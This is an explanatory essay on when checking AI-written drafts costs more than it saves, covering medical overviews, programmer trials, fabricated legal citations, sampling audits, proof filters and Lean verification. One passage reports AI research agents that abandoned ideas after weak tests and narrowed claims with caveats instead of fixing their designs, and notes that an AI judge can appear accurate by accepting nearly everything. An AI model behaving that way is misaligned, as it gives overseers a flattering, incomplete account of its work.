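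How much retrieval helps depends on what it retrieves. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated. Built-in web search improved the results only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of those articles, the average score more than tripled. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models could largely copy the answer. The experiment shows the value of a source that someone has already checked, but it is a weaker test of how well a model can weigh raw evidence.

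Retrieval also does not fix some common failures. A false claim goes uncorrected if the checker never examines it, and models can misread good evidence in similar ways. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical passages to ten models from eight families, they again found the abstentions and overturned verdicts they had seen in the small model. For the gout overview, a checker that quotes the guideline's exact sentence is therefore better than one whose only advantage is coming from a different company, because the rheumatologist can compare the sentence with the claim in a few seconds.

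## When checking costs more than the answer saves

An AI-written draft can cost more time than it saves, because somebody has to check it. Whether it was worth having depends on three quantities:

> net value = drafting time saved − checking and repair time − expected loss from missed errors

Drafting time saved is the time it would take to write the text by hand, minus the time spent asking the chatbot and reading its answer. Checking and repair time covers finding the evidence, comparing it with each claim and correcting errors. The expected loss is the average number of errors that remain, multiplied by the harm each one does. This harm must also be measured in hours, such as the time a colleague loses by acting on a wrong interval. An injury to a patient can't be measured in hours, but the formula can still show how harmless an error would have to be for a shortcut to be worthwhile.

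### The overview with 60 claims

The gout overview saves the rheumatologist four hours of writing. The two postgraduates who checked answers for HalluHard took five minutes per claim. At that pace, the rheumatologist needs five hours to check all 60 claims, an hour more than the overview saves. If 5% of the claims are wrong, correcting the three errors at ten minutes each takes another half hour.

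Checking only 15 claims takes 75 minutes and leaves 2 hours and 45 minutes of the time saved, but the 45 unchecked claims contain 2.25 errors on average.

The first row of this table assumes five minutes to check each claim, a 5% error rate and a checker who catches every error in the claims they check. Each other row changes one of these assumptions. The table leaves out repair time.

| | All 60 checked: hours gained | Errors left | 15 checked: hours gained | Errors left |
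|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | −1.0 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 minutes per claim | 1.5 | 0 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| 10 minutes per claim | −6.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1% of claims wrong | −1.0 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.45 |
| 10% of claims wrong | −1.0 | 0 | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| Checker catches 70% of errors | −1.0 | 0.9 | 2.75 | 2.5 |

A full check breaks even at four minutes per claim. The postgraduates may actually have taken two and a half minutes, so a full check could save an hour and a half or lose an hour. The last row is, if anything, generous, since the DeepFact experts working alone caught only 53% to 72% of the falsified claims.

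### When a claim is worth checking

Leaving out repair time, it pays to check a claim if:

> error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error > minutes per claim

Under the starting assumptions, checking a claim is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 100 minutes. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, the threshold rises to 143 minutes. For a model that gets 1% of its claims wrong, the threshold is 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. Better models therefore make it harder to justify checking a minor claim.

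If every error did the same harm, a partial check would never be the best choice. If each error were as bad as losing less than 80 minutes, three errors would do less harm than losing the four hours saved, and the rheumatologist would do best to use the overview unchecked. If each were worse than losing 80 minutes, the rheumatologist would do better to write the overview by hand, because a full check would take an hour more than the overview saves and a partial check would leave too many errors.

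A partial check is worth doing when the harm is concentrated in a few claims. Suppose an error in any of 15 claims about doses, intervals and exceptions would waste ten hours, and an error in any of the other 45 would waste 20 minutes. On average, using the overview unchecked then loses four and a quarter hours, checking every claim loses one hour, and checking only those 15 saves two. But if the rheumatologist catches only 70% of the errors in the 15 claims, the two-hour saving becomes a 15-minute loss.

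A rheumatologist writing an overview alone would also make some mistakes, so only the additional errors should count against the chatbot's draft. The comparison so far is unfair because it assumes the rheumatologist would make none. When the Indian eye surgeons answered patients' questions, the answers they wrote from scratch included more harmful ones than the answers that started from a draft they could edit.

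### Programmers with and without AI

Programming is a good test of the formula because researchers can time whole tasks, including the checking and repair. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, describes two such trials. The first ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). These developers spent more time prompting the AI and dealing with its output than they saved in writing code.

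The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part before, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved time for either group.

METR considers these data unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some developers, and those who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a task took. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates,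 but says the data are very weak evidence of how large it is. The 19% slowdown comes from early 2025 and is a poor guide to the effect of current tools.

Even in the second trial, the gain depended on the task. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea in advance of where AI would save time.

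In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew people had misjudged their own speedup before.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025. Within a year, AI was to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it joins the shared code. The company reached the target in the tenth month:

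| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46. They found little sign that developers had gamed the target, since pull requests became larger and the share of new features and bug fixes grew.

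Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author.

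The company kept its drafting gain partly by cutting human checking, so the third term of the formula matters most here. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did fixes soon after AI-written changes. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slow damage because, as He and colleagues point out, these measures miss many defects and any code that has become harder to maintain.

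The formula also leaves out the price of the tools. Spending on Claude Code, one of the AI coding tools the company used, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The company set no limit on this spending and had many new code repositories, where AI helped most, so other companies will probably see smaller gains.

Estimates of how much code AI lets people write cover only the time saved in writing it. Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours to reproduce. These estimates don't include the time colleagues spent reviewing the code.

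### Support agents and scientists

Checking takes much less time when each draft is short and the reader already knows the problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, and that less experienced agents gained most. An agent has only a few suggested lines to read, knows what the customer asked, and often hears back quickly if the advice fails. This is probably one reason agents resolved more issues even though they had to check the suggestions.

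Scientific results take far longer to check. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of this time into more research, but reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output. Faster drafting had moved the bottleneck to testing and checking. AI helps less with that work, and Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes the same contrast between desk work and laboratory work.

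The seven hours are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's first trial gives reason to distrust such estimates. They may also leave out small checks that people no longer notice. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, all but one of whom used language models. Many distrusted the tools but kept using them, partly for fear of falling behind. They described repeatedly running into a failure, adding a safeguard, and finding a reason to accept the remaining risk, which is work that usage statistics do not record.

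Scientists seem to put more effort into harder requests. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. These figures cover only follow-ups inside the chat, not checks against a paper or an experiment.

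### The verification-value paradox in law

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI will bring a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. The argument is that lawyers have to check all of the output, because language models have no built-in connection to the facts, nobody can see how they reach an answer, and lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court and must stand behind everything they file. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in a commentary for a general audience, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

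Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a lawyer who asks a chatbot for research that would normally take ten hours and gets an answer with 25 citations. According to the article, confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. At HalluHard's five minutes per citation, the checking would take about two hours.

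Even at eight hours, the lawyer saves two hours, unless some bad citations need replacing. The ten hours of work without AI already include reading the cases in the brief, and AI cannot save that time. This is a better reason for modest expectations than the paradox, because it does not depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian online magazine Slaw, objects that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. On this view, AI turns the lawyer from an author into an editor, and editing a mediocre first draft is faster than starting from a blank page. The reply also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on whether cases that AI finds take longer to verify than others. It adds that lawyers should not use general chatbots for legal research and that people make mistakes too. It claims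 that many litigators cite cases they have never read.

A reader commenting on Slaw replied that a made-up case is a new kind of burden, because a lawyer can search for a long time before concluding that the case does not exist. Textbooks and citation indexes do not cause this problem. The reader also pointed out that many lawyers use general chatbots, whether or not they should.

Neither side has timed lawyers at work, so the size of the effect is unknown. Yuvaraj is right that checking takes a lot of work when a court will rely on every sentence. But the formula doesn't imply that checking time rises along with the time saved. If a faster tool cuts drafting from ten hours to one, the lawyer still has the same 25 cases to read. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a more useful distinction between low-stakes tasks that need little checking and core legal work that needs a lot.

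Lawyers could check less if they knew where a tool tends to fail. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who must decide what to check in a draft with no evidence of how the tool performs on that task. Opinion 512, ethics guidance from the American Bar Association, allows less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool's results. Without such tests, a lawyer can only check everything or accept a serious risk. Past experience with a tool can't always replace tests, because developers keep changing their models, sometimes without changing the name.

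### Who pays when nobody checks

The formula so far assumes that one person writes the answer, checks it and bears the loss from any errors. In practice, a lawyer who skips the check saves time, while an opponent or a judge finds the errors. *AI Debt* (2026) compares this to a loan. An author who sends out AI-written work before anyone has validated it takes on an obligation to fix it later. The debt has a principal and an interest rate, and often someone other than the borrower repays it.

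For example, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in New York, Affable's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025. According to Judge Failla's order, 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant found most of the fake cases within days, along with eight real cases that did not contain the quotations attributed to them.

That lawyer wrote to Affable's lawyer, who promised a corrected brief and asked the colleague to "run" it, which the judge took to mean checking its citations. The colleague refused, and refused again when Affable's lawyer called. Affable's lawyer later told the court that there had been no time to visit a law library and that three rounds of AI review had replaced a manual check. Checking 60 citations at five minutes each would have taken five hours.

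Two more filings from the same lawyer contained false citations. Because of them, Failla struck Affable's filings and entered judgment against the company. According to the order, the court and the other parties had spent significant resources investigating the filings. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers were told to apply for fees that Affable's lawyer would have to pay.

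In October 2026, in what appears to be the same case, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge said they got the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, $39,000 pays for nearly 100 hours of work, about 20 times what the check would have taken. Some of that work was probably letters and argument rather than checking, but an honest check would have made that unnecessary too.

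### What sanctions do and do not repay

Sanctions are meant to change a lawyer's calculation. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because penalties have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it. In the formula, a penalty raises the author's loss from a missed error. The incentive is real, but it has not reached everyone:

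- In August 2026, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.
- In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 for a brief with invented witnesses, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT to summarize the trial of a client who is serving a life sentence for murder. A public defender has taken over the appeal.
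- In November, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers over false authorities that the court itself had discovered, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

A fine punishes the lawyer but does not pay back the people who did the checking. In the New Mexico case, the public defender has to start again on someone else's appeal, and in Delaware the court did the search. Orders to repay costs can come closer to covering what the checking cost. In Canada, a lawyer who used fabricated citations has to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in the country according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). These few cases are not a fair sample, but in them the cost orders are several times larger than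 the fines.

Courts will probably have more citations to check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT and found that the rate of hallucinated legal citations did not consistently fall. Courts are also receiving more filings, with more citations in each. Software can do only some of the checking. On 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted hallucinations, the best automated checker had an F1 score of 68.8%, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. Misrepresented cases were the hardest to detect, and they are also the most likely to change the outcome of a lawsuit.

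Penalties for lawyers have little effect on people who cannot afford a lawyer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems. Most did not mention any checking, though some people may have checked without saying so. Before acting on the AI's advice, some people posted it for others to evaluate. This is sensible for someone without a lawyer, but it leaves the checking to unpaid strangers who may know little law.

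### Colleagues, reviewers and maintainers

"Workslop" is AI-written work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells workplace coaching, surveyed 1,150 US employees about it. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. If the sender saved less time than that, the organization lost time overall.

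In software, the extra work can come months later, when someone has to change code that nobody fully understood. A paper by He and colleagues cites research by Xu and colleagues in which AI-assisted programming left more maintenance work to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on AI-assisted code had no more trouble with it than with other code. The extra work may therefore come more from the volume of code than from its quality.

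Scientific journals face a similar problem because most reviewers are volunteers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas, and calls for new ways to sustain peer review.

*AI Debt* proposes that organizations measure time across the whole workflow instead of the author's time alone, set rules for when work counts as done, and give rights to the people who receive it. These proposals are untested, but arithmetic supports checking early. Suppose the rheumatologist sends the unchecked overview to eight colleagues, and each of them checks the same 15 claims. Together they spend ten hours checking a draft that saved the rheumatologist four hours, so the department loses six hours overall. If the rheumatologist checks the 15 claims first and puts the guideline's page number next to each one, the department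 saves 2 hours and 45 minutes, as long as the colleagues trust those checks and don't repeat them.

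## Which claims need human judgement

Checking every claim in the gout overview would take about five hours, and the rheumatologist has only 75 minutes. That time does the most good on claims where each minute of checking prevents the most harm:

> priority = chance of error × chance that the check catches it × harm if wrong ÷ minutes to check

If harm is also measured in minutes, a priority of 2 means that each minute of checking saves two minutes on average.

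### Choosing 15 claims out of 60

The rheumatologist first lists the claims, one per line, and next to each writes rough estimates of the chance of error, the harm an error would do, and the time needed to check it. The chance of error is higher for niche facts, for details that change when the model answers again, and for anything an automated checker flags. The harm depends on what a reader would do with the claim, and the checking time depends mostly on whether the source is at hand.

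The earlier calculations used a 5% chance of error for every claim. The invented estimates below vary by type of claim but still add up to about three errors in 60 claims. We assume that a check catches every error.

| Claims about | Number | Chance of error | Time lost per error | Minutes per check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When and how far to raise a dose | 4 | 12% | 10 hours | 4 | 18 |
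| Exceptions, such as weak kidneys | 5 | 10% | 10 hours | 7 | 8.6 |
| Starting and maximum doses | 6 | 5% | 10 hours | 4 | 7.5 |
| Uric acid targets | 3 | 1% | 10 hours | 3 | 2 |
| Trial results | 10 | 10% | 1 hour | 10 | 0.6 |
| Authors, titles and dates of sources | 12 | 4% | 20 minutes | 2 | 0.4 |
| Background on gout and its drugs | 20 | 1% | 20 minutes | 5 | 0.04 |

The first three rows contain 15 claims and take 75 minutes to check. Errors in the overview would waste 14.3 hours on average, and these claims account for 12.8 of those hours. Spending the rheumatologist's same 75 minutes on randomly chosen claims would prevent the loss of only about three and a half hours.

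Trial results are as likely to be wrong as the exceptions, but they rank much lower because their errors do less harm and they take longer to check. The uric acid targets come next. Checking all three would take nine minutes and save 18 minutes on average, which justifies going slightly over budget. A check with a priority below 1 takes more time than it saves.

The estimates of error can be rough, since starting and maximum doses would stay in the top 15 unless their chance of error were below about 1.3%. Estimates of harm need more care and specialist knowledge, because a layperson may not realize that a wrong interval matters more than a wrong publication date. A claim that could directly injure a patient belongs at the top of the list whatever its score.

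The list also leaves out anything the overview fails to mention. Lee and colleagues report that when someone asked an early version of their food science tool why spinach is good for gout, the software looked up gout but did not recognize spinach as something to search for. The only sign of this was a missing row in a table. The rheumatologist should add a line for each topic that the overview ought to cover, such as the anti-inflammatory drug in the first months of treatment.

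### Sampling the claims that rank low

If the estimates are wrong, the 45 claims that nobody checks could contain serious errors. Checking a few of them at random is a way to find out. The sample has to be random because checking only the claims that look doubtful would reveal little about the rest.

Checking a sample of ten claims would take about 50 minutes. If two of the 45 claims are wrong, the sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 73% if five are wrong and 94% if ten are. Even with five wrong claims, more than a quarter of samples would contain no errors, so an error-free sample is weak evidence about a single overview.

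Sampling works better across many overviews. A department that receives 20 of them could check three low-ranking claims from each, for a sample of 60. This adds about 16 minutes per overview. If all 60 claims are right, the department can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such claims are wrong. Based on the estimates in the table, it should expect about two errors. Six or more would suggest that the estimates are too low, and the department could then raise the estimated chance of error for the types of claim where the errors turned up. Even one error that would have hurt a patient is a reason to raise the estimate of harm.

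### Estimating accuracy from a small audit

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate a model's accuracy when people can check only some of its answers. The model states its confidence in each answer. Auditors group the answers by confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by its share of all answers.

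Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 claims from a chatbot, which stated 800 with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. Reviewers check 40 of the high-confidence claims and find 38 right (95%), then check 10 of the low-confidence claims and find 7 right (70%). The estimated accuracy for all 1,000 claims is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the reviewers had checked only the low-confidence claims, they would have estimated 70%. The method works even if the model is overconfident, because the reviewers use its stated confidence only to sort the claims into groups.

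Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which the model got 80.5% right. Each audit grouped the answers by confidence and checked 200 of them to estimate the model's accuracy. The estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when checks were allocated in proportion to group size, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence with proportional allocation reduces the number of checks needed by only about a fifth. For most departments, a random sample is simpler and nearly as good.

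Another approach is to have an AI judge mark every answer and use people only to measure how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 84% of all answers. The model's accuracy is then (84 − 40) ÷ (95 − 40), or 80%. But people still have to label enough right and wrong answers to measure the first two rates. In the study, this approach needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images.

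Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a plain audit. When most answers are right, a judge can look accurate by accepting nearly everything, even if it is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, and the main calculations assume that human labels are always right. But reviewers of an overview miss some errors, so an audit tends to overstate accuracy. If 5% of claims are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of the errors, the measured error rate will be about 3.5%.

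### Filtering candidates before experts read them

Sometimes an expert has to find a few good items among many bad ones, such as the valid proofs among hundreds that an AI has written. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that rejects some candidates and passes all the rest to experts to read. The filter should reject as many invalid candidates as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones, such as 5%. Overall accuracy would be a poor target, because if only 2% of candidates are valid, a filter that rejects everything is 98% accurate.

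If p is the share of candidates that are valid, R the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects, and L the share of valid ones that it loses, then:

> candidates read per valid one found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) ÷ (p(1 − L))

The OSVerify filter has two stages, because confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. First, a language model splits a solution into halves and quarters and looks for errors in the whole and in each part. The second stage examines each proposed error 16 times, each time classing it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. If enough of the 16 checks class any one error as serious, the filter rejects the solution.

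Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on 402 solutions to mathematics problems. They deliberately used fairly weak models and gave them no answer key or proof checker. For comparison, the same model judged each whole solution 16 times, and the votes decided whether to reject it. With a limit of 5% on lost valid solutions, the results for the model gpt-oss-120b were:

| Share of invalid solutions rejected | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify after extra training |
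|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Experts would, on average, have 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than with voting, or 57% fewer after the extra training. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid. Without a filter, experts would read 50 candidates for each valid one. At the rates for research problems, they would read about 34 with voting and 23 with OSVerify.

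These figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds using the same solutions they tested. In a separate test, they set the threshold in advance using 100 other valid solutions to Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none of either. This is encouraging, but with only 50 valid solutions in the test, the true share of valid solutions rejected could be above 10%. Setting a threshold in advance also requires a set of solutions known to be valid, which is hard to get in fields where valid solutions are rare.

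The limit for the gout overview should instead apply to the share of false claims that get through the filter, because nobody reads the claims that pass. Experts do read every proof that passes, so an invalid one takes up their time but does no further harm.

### Where a machine can check every step

How much work is left for people depends on what can settle the question:

| Task | What can settle it | What people still have to judge |
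|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what the author meant |
| Existence of a cited source | Databases and library catalogues | References with no match |
| Dose in a guideline | The page with the dosing table | Whether the edition, wording and exceptions match |
| Computer program | Automated tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Treatment for one patient, or the value of a research paper | No single document or test | The whole question |

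*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step of a formal proof has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are too many steps for people. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

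According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, there was no human-readable paper, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, reading that much would take one person more than ten years of full-time work. The checking took a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

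1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent programs checked it, including two with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

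Only the first of these requires mathematical judgement. The fourth uses several different programs to guard against faults in Lean itself, which had a bug earlier in 2026 that could have caused it to accept a false proof.

Judging the statement can be harder than it sounds. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post adds that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that the code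 had passed the checker could have assumed that it did.

### Where experts have to judge quality

A research paper can be free of false statements and still not be worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

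They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had already raised many of the same faults, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But they listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the design. The human experts added a judgement of which faults were fatal, much as the rheumatologist adds an estimate of harm.

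Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. These two facts probably did not change the verdicts, because the agents' write-ups were so poor. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite the two rejections as evidence. All three worked on that study, so the essay adds an interpretation but no independent confirmation.

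The opposing view is that AI will take over checking too. One reason to take it seriously, according to Kirgis and colleagues, is that a program that reliably judged research could be used to train better research agents. They could not tell whether their own AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers under review deserved rejection and the reviewers might reject everything. OSVerify offers stronger evidence. Using leading commercial models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions survived after corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake in another paper that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

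More work could also be put into a form that machines can check. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, the mathematician Terence Tao suggests large mathematical challenges in which proof assistants verify the solutions. This is promising for mathematics, where claims can be stated formally and exactly. In medicine, software could compare the doses in an overview with a guideline's table, but it couldn't tell from a table whether the advice suits a patient with several illnesses. Automated checking will probably keep finding more errors, but there is still little evidence that it can decide which ones matter.

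### Who answers for the result

Legal rules hold people responsible for a result even when software did much of the work. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a signed filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have support or are likely to have it. Lawyers can delegate the checking, as the Delaware lawyer did, but they remain responsible for it.

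Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. Organizations that use such systems must give this role to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act also generally requires two people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data before anyone acts on it.

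The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital needs to confirm which date applies to its systems. A general chatbot that a rheumatologist uses for an overview is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the rheumatologist still has a doctor's ordinary duty of care to patients.

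A signature identifies who is responsible, but it does not prove that anyone checked the work. For example, the Delaware lawyer vouched for a corrected brief that still misrepresented a case. *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to rubber-stamp work, and that those who face no consequences for errors will pay less attention. It offers no data, but the flight simulator studies of automation bias are consistent with its argument.

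A signature is better evidence of a careful review when it comes with a record of the check. For each of the 15 claims, the rheumatologist could note the page of the guideline, the verdict and the time spent. If looking up a claim takes five minutes, someone who approves all 60 in ten minutes can have looked up at most two. Planting errors among the claims and counting how many the reviewer catches would measure care more directly.

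### Whether people keep the skill to check

A reviewer who has stopped writing overviews may eventually stop noticing wrong intervals. The 2026 paper *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* argues that overreliance on chatbots causes deskilling. NWQuantum's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how mathematicians traditionally spend years as students working through technical details, which teaches them to tell whether a proof is promising. Someone who hands those details to an AI may never develop that judgement.

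Some of the clearest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The drop is worrying because these doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, and differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop.

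Using an AI assistant can also reduce how much people learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers work with a code library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who did not. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs. The quiz came right after the task, so it did not measure how people's skills would change over years.

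People can also learn from AI. When the assistant in the customer support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond went offline, agents who had been using it still resolved issues faster than they had before they had it. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, which drew on the habits of the best agents. This shows that they got better at the job, but not that they could notice when the assistant was wrong.

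How much people learn while using AI probably depends largely on how they use it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who left the coding to it, although participants chose how to work and the groups may have differed in other ways. A department could ask trainees to find the dose and interval in the guideline themselves before they open the overview. This would take a few minutes per claim and give trainees practice on the claims that most need checking.
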